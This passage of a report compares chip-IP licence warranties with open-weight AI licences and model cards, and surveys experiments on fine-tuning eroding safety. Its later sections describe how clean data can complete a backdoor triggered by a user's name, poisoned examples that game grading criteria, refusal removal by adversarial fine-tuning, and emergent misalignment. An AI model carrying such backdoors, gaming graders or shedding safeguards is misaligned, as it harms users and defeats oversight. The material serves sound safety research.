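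Regression testing finds the fault only if one of the old tests includes a slow device. If a simulated device responds after 20,000 ticks, the old controller accepts the response but the new one has already timed out, so the test fails. But long waits make simulations slow, so the test writer may well have made every device respond within 100 ticks, in which case both controllers would pass every test.

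Only some kinds of coverage would expose the gap. Line coverage records which lines of code have run. The faulty comparison runs on every tick of a wait, so that line looks thoroughly tested. Toggle coverage records whether each bit has ever switched between 0 and 1. It would look odd here, because a counter that never gets past 5,088 leaves at least the top six of its 19 bits at zero in every test. Functional coverage uses a list of situations that engineers chose to test. If the list included "a device answers after 0.9 milliseconds", someone would have to write that test, and the edited controller would fail it.

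Designers tend to neglect error cases such as timeouts. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari of Axiomise, a verification company, describes finding bugs in such cases in the first two or three weeks of project after project, because the designers had run out of time. Axiomise has an interest in telling this story, but it closely matches the example.

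Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification (proof-based methods, including equivalence checking) and other advanced techniques had fewer respins, in which a design is corrected and manufactured again. This is some evidence that better methods help, but it is only a correlation. Well-funded teams may both buy the tools and make fewer mistakes.

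### Safety elements and their assumptions

Under ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, car makers and their suppliers need both passing tests and a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, including when parts of it fail. Foster writes in Siemens' article that the standard requires safety mechanisms, redundancy and comprehensive analysis of corner cases, and that this greatly increases the amount of verification.

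Vendors of licensed cores don't know which vehicle the cores will end up in. A timeout that is harmless in a car radio might be dangerous in a braking system. ISO 26262 therefore allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component meant for safety-related use but not designed for a particular vehicle system. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions, and develops the component to meet them.

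The conditions the customer has to satisfy are usually called assumptions of use. The supplier lists them in a safety manual, which also describes the component's safety mechanisms and how to use them. The company that builds the component into a system must then check that each assumption holds in that system.

A safety manual for the bus controller might assume that the clock runs at 30 MHz and that software resets the bus within ten milliseconds of a timeout. A licensee that runs the controller at 300 MHz breaks the first assumption even if it hasn't edited the code. It can either return to 30 MHz or change the design and carry out an impact analysis.

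An impact analysis identifies the kind of change proposed, the parts of the design and the documents it affects, the people who need to be involved, and the possible effects on safety. For the counter, the affected items would include the timeout requirement, the RTL, the tests, and the failure analysis, which lists how each part could fail and what would detect the failure. The failure analysis would need to cover the wider counter's four additional storage bits, since a stray particle could flip any of them. The licensee then repeats whatever verification the change has undermined.

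Unlike a rule that any edit voids the vendor's assurances, this method keeps the vendor's evidence usable for the parts that the change demonstrably doesn't reach. The licensee must supply the argument for the rest. The method depends on tracing a change through the design, which is much easier with RTL than with a model's weights. A vendor could still forbid RTL edits altogether in its safety manual. Core vendors usually share these manuals only with licensees, so outsiders can't easily tell how common such bans are.

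### How much chip testing misses

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, a survey company, have regularly asked engineers since 2007 how their verification projects turned out. The latest results, in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, come from 604 people, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits (ICs or ASICs) and 284 on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs).

Only 5% of the IC/ASIC group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. Siemens reported 14.4% for 2024. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives 24% for 2022, when 980 engineers took part, and Siemens gives an average of about 30% for the twenty years before that.

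The actual decline may be less steep than the reported one. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022, and from 2024 used a sample provider that screened them for relevant experience. Siemens therefore advises against treating results from before and after the switch as measurements of the same population. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample was also drawn from industry lists.

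The drop from 14.4% to 5% is better supported, if the two surveys recruited in the same way. With about 320 answers, random sampling error on the 5% is only two or three percentage points. The mix of projects could still have affected the result, because the 2026 survey drew particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

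A respin happens because someone found a problem before production, so a low rate of first-silicon success also doesn't mean that 95% of projects sold faulty chips. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. The low rate does show that simulation and proofs on the design files miss many problems that turn up once a physical chip exists.

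The FPGA results are more direct evidence of faults reaching customers. Siemens reports that 98% of the FPGA participants who answered the question had at least one non-trivial bug escape into production. Teams can often repair an FPGA design by loading a new file, so they may accept more risk than they would if a bug could require a new mask set. Still, FPGA projects spent an average of 51% of their time on verification, compared with 49% for IC/ASIC projects.

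Foster writes in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that logic and functional errors are still a major reason for respins, alongside firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. His summary gives no percentages, but according to SemiWiki, about half of failures in an earlier round came from logic or functional flaws. Schirrmeister gave a figure of 70% for design errors caused by changes in the specification. Relying on that figure would be unwise, because he then described the problem as somebody misunderstanding the specification, which is a different mistake.

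None of these headline figures separates edited cores from new designs, so we can't use them to estimate how often an edit causes a respin. They do suggest that even a careful licensee will miss some faults, especially those that arise between blocks. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail even though each block is correct, the tests have met their coverage targets, and the formal proofs have succeeded. The bus controller's timer and its bus-sharing logic could fail together in this way.

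Licensees also differ in skill. Foster argues that the decline in first-silicon success is worst among "system companies", such as car makers and cloud providers that used to buy chips and now design their own. Siemens reports that many of them underestimate verification at the start of a project, although the article gives no separate success rate for them. A company like that can buy the same equivalence checker as an established chipmaker, but it may not have anyone who thinks to ask what happens when a device takes 0.9 milliseconds to answer.

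## What open-weight licences and model cards promise

The common open-weight licences exclude every warranty from the moment of download, so there is no warranty for fine-tuning to void. A company that finds a fault in a model has no warranty claim, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model, while a chip company can sometimes make a claim against the vendor for a fault in a part of the core it didn't modify. Developers publish detailed safety results in model cards, the documentation that accompanies a release, but the licences don't warrant those results.

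### No warranty at download

Many developers release open-weight models under MIT or Apache 2.0, two short licences long used for ordinary software. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) lists GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, under MIT, and Mistral 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Meta did the same a year later for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Both licences let anyone change the material and pass it on, supply it "as is", and exclude liability for damage, though Apache makes an exception where the law requires one.

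In May 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, published OpenMDW 1.1, a licence written for models rather than software. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it and listed 19 NVIDIA models among those released under it, including some from the Nemotron family, on whose architecture Salesforce built Koa. Its disclaimer is broader than the MIT licence's and excludes any promise of accuracy or freedom from "latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable". An unsafe answer is usually a latent defect, because nobody notices it until somebody asks a question that triggers it. OpenMDW also makes the recipient solely responsible for any due diligence on the model.

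Other developers write their own terms. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it used the MIT licence with an added paragraph about displaying the model's name, which Willison (2026) quotes. The licence kept MIT's usual disclaimer, which covers "the software" (ScanCode LicenseDB, *moonshot-ai-modified-mit-2025*). The disclaimer in the *Kimi-K3* licence is longer and also covers "any output and results therefrom". That addition matters for a case like the heater manufacturer's, where the customer gets burned by following the model's output.

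Meta's Llama 4 licence also disclaims warranties on outputs. It requires licensees to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, much as Rambus does with its licensees. Google's terms for Gemma 3 include a similar warranty disclaimer and leave the user to judge whether modifying the model is appropriate.

None of these disclaimers depends on fine-tuning, and in that respect they resemble Intel's licence for reference designs.

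NVIDIA (2026) came a little closer to a promise in the licence it published in April, shortly before it adopted OpenMDW. The company "confirms" there that its works are commercially usable and that people may distribute derivatives. But both statements are about permission, not how a model behaves.

The licences differ on whom the disclaimer protects. OpenMDW protects "the providers of the Model Materials" but doesn't define providers. If the heater manufacturer passed its derivative to a retailer under the same licence, the manufacturer would probably count as a provider too. The K3 licence limits the liability of Moonshot AI, its affiliates and copyright holders. A fine-tuner might not be a copyright holder, so it would be wise to write its own limitation of liability.

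### A warranty from someone else

Clause 9 of Apache 2.0 allows anyone who redistributes the work or a derivative to offer support, a warranty or an indemnity, and to charge for it. They may do so only on their own behalf, and they must agree to cover the other contributors' losses if those contributors are sued as a result.

Suppose a consultancy fine-tunes Muse Glimmer for the heater manufacturer. It tests the fine-tuned model on 500 questions about bypassing safety cut-offs and, for a fee, warrants that the model will refuse at least 490 of them. If the model refuses only 300, the manufacturer has a claim against the consultancy. Meta has promised nothing, and if the manufacturer sues Meta over the consultancy's warranty, the consultancy has to pay Meta's costs.

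The warranty comes from the company that made the change and tested the result. This seems a better model for fine-tuning than a warranty that lapses, because the original developer can't know what the consultancy's training data contained. MIT, OpenMDW and the K3 licence have no equivalent clause, but they don't stop a fine-tuner from making its own promises.

The indemnity in clause 9, though, covers only liability that a contributor incurs because the redistributor accepted an extra obligation. If the harmed customer sues Meta for negligence on grounds unrelated to the consultancy's warranty, clause 9 does not protect Meta.

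### Claims that the model infringes

Chip vendors are most generous about intellectual property. Four of the six chip licences examined earlier keep the vendor's infringement cover in place after an edit, unless the edit caused the infringement. Under OpenMDW, by contrast, the recipient alone must clear any rights that others hold in the model. The recipient also loses its licence if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first.

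Lawyers disagree about how serious that is. Chestek, in *For Approval*, would not tell users that OpenMDW is an acceptable open-source licence, because of "the potential for termination at the licensor's whim". Richard Fontana of Red Hat, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, was milder. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. Fontana also expects some people to think the copyright part goes too far, because they object to developers training models on open-source code.

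Losing the licence could be worse for a fine-tuner than losing a warranty. The fine-tuned model contains the original weights, or numbers computed from them, so a company that lost its rights to the original would probably have to stop using its own version too.

### Conditions on what people do with the model

Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) presents the open weights as a way for customers to take control of their AI and customise it with their own data. According to TechTarget, Amazon helped develop OpenMDW but wrote a separate licence for Ergo. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Amazon Ergo* that this licence lets people fine-tune the model and sell the result as long as they include the licence with every copy.

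Amazon's use policy contains some of the conditions a conditional disclaimer would need. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users for decisions with serious consequences in credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also states that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under Article 6 of the European Union's AI Act, such as selecting job applicants. Cornelißen concludes that anyone who builds such a system bears the risk alone.

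These conditions depend on how someone uses the model, and fine-tuning doesn't trigger them. The chip vendors' conditions on aircraft and life support also depend on use. According to IntuitionLabs, Tencent also bars the use of its Hunyuan models for high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as medicine, credit and critical infrastructure.

One of Amazon's rules does concern modification, forbidding users to deliberately circumvent the model's safeguards. Within a day of the release, people were circulating variants that did this on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Cornelißen warns that using one breaches the licence. The heater manufacturer, however, had no wish to remove a refusal when it trained its model on transcripts of obliging staff, so on a natural reading it has broken no rule. Its customers may still face the same dangerous answer as customers of somebody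 who removed the safeguards on purpose. Because the rule depends on intent, it leaves out careless fine-tuners, the people a duty to retest would be for.

All these conditions also assume that the fine-tuner needs the developer's permission. Copyright protects RTL, which is source code, but it is less clear that it protects weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data at that point" and contains no copyrightable work. If he is right, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, or on other rights such as database rights, and may find it harder to enforce conditions against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

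### What Meta reports about Muse Glimmer

Developers are much more forthcoming in model cards. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer gives scores on two safety tests and compares them with those of two rival models of similar size. *Optime 30B*, by arpecious, reproduces the card at length.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren AgentDojo: share of attacks that succeed in hijacking the model | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
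| CI Memories: rate of privacy violations | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |

Lower is better in both rows. Meta also measured the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, because that knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and rated the risk "moderate or lower". It gave the same rating for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but inferred those two ratings from Muse Glimmer being generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, an earlier model with the same rating. That inference is reasonable for the released model, but much less reassuring for a derivative that someone has trained specifically to find software flaws.

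The heater manufacturer would look for a refusal rate in the model card. Meta lists the refusal of harmful requests among the four areas it mainly tested, but the card includes no score for it.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested systems in which safeguards filtered the user's prompts and the model's replies. It released the weights, two compressed versions, a vision component and a small model that speeds up text generation, but no filter. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them alone is therefore running a different system from those Meta tested, even before any fine-tuning. Meta does recommend adding guardrails, and describes the model as one part of a larger system.

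Meta acknowledges in the card that testing to date "has not, and could not, cover all scenarios." It advises developers to do their own safety testing and tuning for their particular applications and languages, and suggests that a person confirm any irreversible action the model proposes. The advice is the same whether or not a developer fine-tunes the model. Meta does not list tests to rerun after fine-tuning, set a pass mark or require developers to report their results. Xilinx is just as vague about what to test, but it requires customers to test any system containing its core, whereas Meta only advises testing. MIPS Technologies gave Cavium the test programs themselves.

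The announcement of Meta's larger open model has the same gap. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says Meta added extra safety training because the weights would be open. A few paragraphs later, it recommends a tool for tuning the model further but does not claim there that the safeguards will survive the tuning.

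Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and fine-tuned the larger model itself, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as it could in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported in the model card that even this version did not reach the level it calls "High" capability. This statement is unusual because it covers derivatives, but it gives a rough upper limit on how much dangerous skill fine-tuning could add at the time. It gives the heater manufacturer no reason to think that its own derivative will still refuse to explain how to bypass a cut-off.

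### Whether a score could be a promise

Xilinx promises that its core will conform substantially to the published data sheet. A model card looks a lot like a data sheet, and Meta's also gives recommended settings for running the model. The card already contains measurements, but the licence lacks a clause that makes the developer answerable for them.

By contrast, OpenMDW includes the documentation that comes with a model in its definition of "Model Materials", and it provides all of these materials without any warranty of accuracy. The K3 licence also counts associated documentation as part of the software. A developer that releases its model card under either licence therefore disclaims the card along with the model. If a buyer had relied on a specific figure in the card, warranty law would determine whether a court would enforce the disclaimer.

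The wording of the results also matters. "Attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time" describes a past test. Amazon comes closer to telling buyers what to expect from Ergo. It tested the model on tasks kept out of the training data, and it believes these are "the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform" on customers' problems. But Amazon phrases this as a belief, and it concerns usefulness, not safety.

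A real promise would also need a tolerance. Models choose words partly at random, so a second run of the same test gives a slightly different score. Suppose the hijacking test had 1,000 independent attempts (an invented figure). The standard error of the result would be

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. A rerun could easily give 26% or 31% with no change to the model. A developer might therefore promise that at most 32% of the attacks would succeed. Buyers might not find that very attractive, since it allows nearly one attack in three.

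The figure is more useful as a baseline, but only if the developer publishes the test as well as the score. A fine-tuner can then run the same test on both models, and if the derivative lets through 60% of attacks, the fine-tuner knows that its training weakened the model's resistance. This is the closest a fine-tuner can get to the chip engineer's comparison of two versions of a circuit, although it covers only the attacks in the test.

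### Names after modification

MIPS Technologies withdrew a core's name once Cavium had modified the core. Meta's Llama licences contain nearly the opposite rule. Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to train or fine-tune a model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" on a website, interface or similar place.

According to IntuitionLabs, Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023 banned people from using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Llama 3.1 replaced the ban with the looser naming requirement, which seems to be meant to secure credit.

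Fine-tuners must use the Llama name under the rule, but they don't have to pass any test first. A shopper who sees a chatbot called "Llama Heater Helper" might reasonably suppose that Meta had some part in checking it. One could defend the rule by comparing "Llama" to the architecture mark that Cavium was allowed to keep, since both identify a family rather than a specific product, but Cavium had to pass a compatibility test before it could use that mark.

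The naming rule no longer covers Meta's newest models. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence gives no general right to use the developer's trademarks, but it lets people use the name in the customary way to describe where a work came from, so "Fine-tuned from Muse Glimmer" should be fine. OpenMDW grants no trademark rights and has no naming rule, and Ergo's licence doesn't require attribution.

Moonshot AI still requires credit from large businesses. If a product uses K3 or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display "Kimi K3", however much the business has changed the model. The wording in Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate. A developer that uses the model to train or improve another one, and distributes the result, can write "Improved using Qwen", so readers at least know that the result is a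 different model.

In practice, a copy of a model can keep its name but perform differently on tests, or change its name and perform the same. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a converted copy of Meta's model that keeps the full original name. Its files include a version with the weights rounded to about four bits each. This rounding, called quantization, makes a model smaller and changes its weights slightly. Meta reports that its own compressed versions of Muse Glimmer lost an average of 0.2% and 1.0% in accuracy across 15 benchmarks, but it gives no separate figure for safety.

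The Optime 30B page on Hugging Face has a new name but reuses Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, including Meta's scores and its listing as the author. Visitors can't tell from the card whether the uploader, arpecious, changed the weights. If they did, every safety figure on the page describes a different model from the one uploaded.

Apache 2.0 offers a partial remedy by requiring anyone who distributes modified files to mark them prominently as changed. Dolan notes that OpenMDW dropped this requirement. This simplifies the licence, but the next user loses the only required notice that they shouldn't rely on the original developer's tests. A conditional disclaimer should restore the requirement.

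### Paid offers

Paying customers can get more protection, mainly against infringement claims. IBM has published models in its Granite family under Apache 2.0, with no warranty for people who download them. It has offered its standard indemnity against intellectual-property claims to customers who use IBM's own models through its commercial watsonx platform.

Amazon Web Services made a similar offer for models that it developed and hosts, such as Nova, whose weights are not open. By 2025 it promised in its service terms to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's rights, except claims that would not have arisen but for the customer's own fine-tuning. This exception uses the same "but for" test that MIPS Technologies and Cavium agreed on in 2003, and is the closest match to a chip clause in any of these terms.

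The test is harder to apply here than it was for Cavium. If a fine-tuned model reproduces a paragraph from a copyrighted manual, someone has to find out whether the original model would have produced it too. They can give both models the same prompt many times, but they may find that the original reproduces the paragraph once in 10,000 attempts and the fine-tuned model once in 50. Fine-tuning would then have made the copying 200 times as likely without being strictly necessary for it.

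These indemnities would not cover a burned hand. Paying customers can also face additional restrictions. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models on its data platform, forbids customers to use them or their derivatives to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence has no such restriction.

Private agreements may contain better terms. Moonshot AI and Amazon both require a company that sells access to their models to sign a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months. Such an agreement would resemble ARM's negotiated deal with Marvell. If any developer warrants how an open-weight model behaves and withdraws the warranty after fine-tuning, the clause is likely to be in one of these agreements.

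| Clause | Where it appears | Model as released | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | MIT, Apache 2.0, OpenMDW 1.1, Kimi K3 | None | None from the original developer |
| Warranty from a redistributor | Apache 2.0, clause 9 | Allowed, at the redistributor's own risk | Allowed, at the redistributor's own risk |
| Warranty on outputs | Kimi K3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 | None | None from the original developer |
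| Clearing other people's rights | OpenMDW 1.1 | Recipient's responsibility | Recipient's responsibility |
| Safeguards | Amazon Ergo | No deliberate circumvention | No deliberate circumvention; no rule on accidental loss |
| Safety testing | Muse Glimmer model card | Advised, with no set tests | Advised, with no set tests |
| Notice of changes | Apache 2.0 | Not needed | Modified files must carry a notice |
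| Name | Llama 4 | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Llama", and a name that begins with "Llama" |
| Name | Kimi K3 | "Kimi K3" on the interface of very large products | Same |
| Infringement indemnity | Amazon Web Services, for its own hosted models | Yes, for outputs | Yes, unless the claim would not have arisen but for the fine-tuning |

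## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes a model's safety

A developer's safety testing usually covers whether a model refuses harmful requests and how much dangerous work it could do if it complied. The refusal results are a poor guide to how a fine-tuned version will behave, because researchers have repeatedly found since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, even when the training data is harmless and the fine-tuner means well. The results on dangerous skills seem to stay more accurate after fine-tuning, but the main evidence for that comes from a single release, gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested before publication by deliberately fine-tuning it for harm.

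### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. They made one pass through each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

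The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
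| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's question.

Even after the worst of these runs, fewer than one in five of Llama's responses received the most harmful score, so fine-tuning weakened its safety training but did not erase it. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, which an average across all 11 would hide.

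Qi and colleagues suggested that a licence could require fine-tuners to pass safety checks chosen by the original developer before releasing a derivative. This requirement would have most of the elements of a conditional disclaimer. None of the model licences described earlier includes it.

### Customer service, medicine and law

Both models in that study are now old. Alpaca and Dolly are also general-purpose datasets, while companies mostly fine-tune on material from their own line of work.

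The closest experiment to the heater manufacturer's case is in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The original models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests on average, but after fine-tuning the figure fell to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details, so removing those may be an easy precaution. The original models were not especially cautious, though, and a model that strongly refuses 90% of the requests before fine-tuning might behave differently.

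Medical fine-tuning has had similar effects. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

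Some published medical models also score worse on safety than the models they were fine-tuned from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, where higher scores mean safer answers. II-Medical-8B scored 4.50, against 5.60 for the original Qwen3-8B. The 32-billion-parameter version lost more, scoring 4.85 against 6.40 for its original. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-relevant measure. Those tests examined how the models handled contradictions and noisy information, which matters to patients even if nobody asks for anything illicit.

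Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the result depended on model size.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives. The changes in safety were large and differed from model to model, and a derivative often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. This is probably the best evidence on ordinary fine-tuning because it covers so many models, and it doesn't support a simple rule that fine-tuning makes models unsafe. It does show that the original model's score is a poor guide to the derivative's safety,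 which is reason enough for the original developer to decline to vouch for the derivative's behaviour.

### Bad behaviour outside the training task

Weaker refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful, but narrow training sometimes also changes how a model answers ordinary questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that gave the effect its name, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on a range of questions unrelated to code.

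An equivalence checker can prove that changing one part of a chip hasn't altered how the rest behaves, but a fine-tuner who has changed a model's coding habits has no comparable way to prove that its medical advice is the same.

Later training on harmless data may not fully undo the damage from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about pictures. After narrow fine-tuning, the model answered a general question about an image by describing a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and an automated judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This single example doesn't show how often misalignment remains after such training.

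### Clean data that completes a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two batches of training data that are harmless separately can produce a bad result together. A fine-tuner who screens each batch on its own would miss the problem.

The researchers' main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The original 5,000 lists produced no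 German even when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as the mixture, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

The proposed explanation is that the first 5,000 lists leave it unclear what the trait belongs to. It could go with the task of continuing number lists or with the name Michael, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Test questions don't involve number lists, so the trait never appears. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears in chats mentioning the name:

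L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% isn't independent support.

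The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but it was weaker. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed the criteria used to mark them, each paired with a system prompt asking for such answers. Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of test questions before training. After training on the poisoned examples alone, the rate under the same prompt was 6.7%. It was 15.7% after training on a mix of one-fifth poisoned examples and four-fifths clean answers. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate for the model trained on this mix was only 4.5%, so a routine check would have found nothing unusual.

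The researchers built these small models and the data for the purpose, but a similar problem could plausibly arise by accident. Suppose the heater manufacturer's northern office gave careless advice, and every transcript from that office carries the tag "Region: North". Careful transcripts from elsewhere could teach the model to be careless only when it sees the tag. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags before mixing data, but haven't tested whether that works. Either way, the manufacturer should test the finished model, because screening the transcripts office by office could miss the problem.

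### How much dangerous skill fine-tuning adds

OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss separate the loss of refusals from the gain in skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own methods.

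The refusals disappeared almost completely. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

The gains in dangerous skill were much smaller. In biology, scores rose on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error. The model also failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it received hints.

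However, the finding that the fine-tuned model stayed below "High" may not hold over time, because training methods and tools have improved since August 2025 and the weights are still in circulation. Wallace and colleagues also list several reasons why they may have underestimated how capable the model could become, including small training sets and simple software tools around the model. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, although its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work.

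OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of modifications that malicious people could feasibly make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language-model families released in 2025 and finds that only the gpt-oss documents report testing such modifications. Other developers may have run similar tests without reporting them.

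### Whether the size of the change predicts the loss

The experiments give little evidence that small changes are safe. If they were, a licence could let a fine-tuner keep relying on the original tests as long as the change stayed under some limit.

The amount of fine-tuning data is a poor measure of the damage to a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken it. The length of training is not much better. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over the Alpaca data didn't necessarily make a model more harmful. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness either rose with more passes or stayed at the higher level it had already reached. However, Qi and colleagues generally saw more damage when training took larger steps or used smaller batches of examples.

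Fraser and colleagues also measured how much a fine-tuned model's safety depends on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, one Llama derivative complied with 73% of the unsafe requests and another, trained identically except for the seed, complied with 82%. Some of the gap may come from randomness in how the models answer.

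The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, the same researchers kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less harm to safety, although the number of questions and the settings were the same. Presumably, the model changes less when it is trained on answers like those it already gives.

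Measuring the change inside the model doesn't solve the problem either. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that training in languages other than English often shifted a model's internal representations less than training in English did, but those smaller shifts still pushed models towards complying too readily or refusing too much.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training on an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to the directions in which a change of weights would affect safety. That makes it look harmless, but the model can still end up somewhere unsafe. A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows why distance alone is misleading. Suppose that both weights start at 0 and that the refusal rate, in per cent, is

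S = 100 − 50x²

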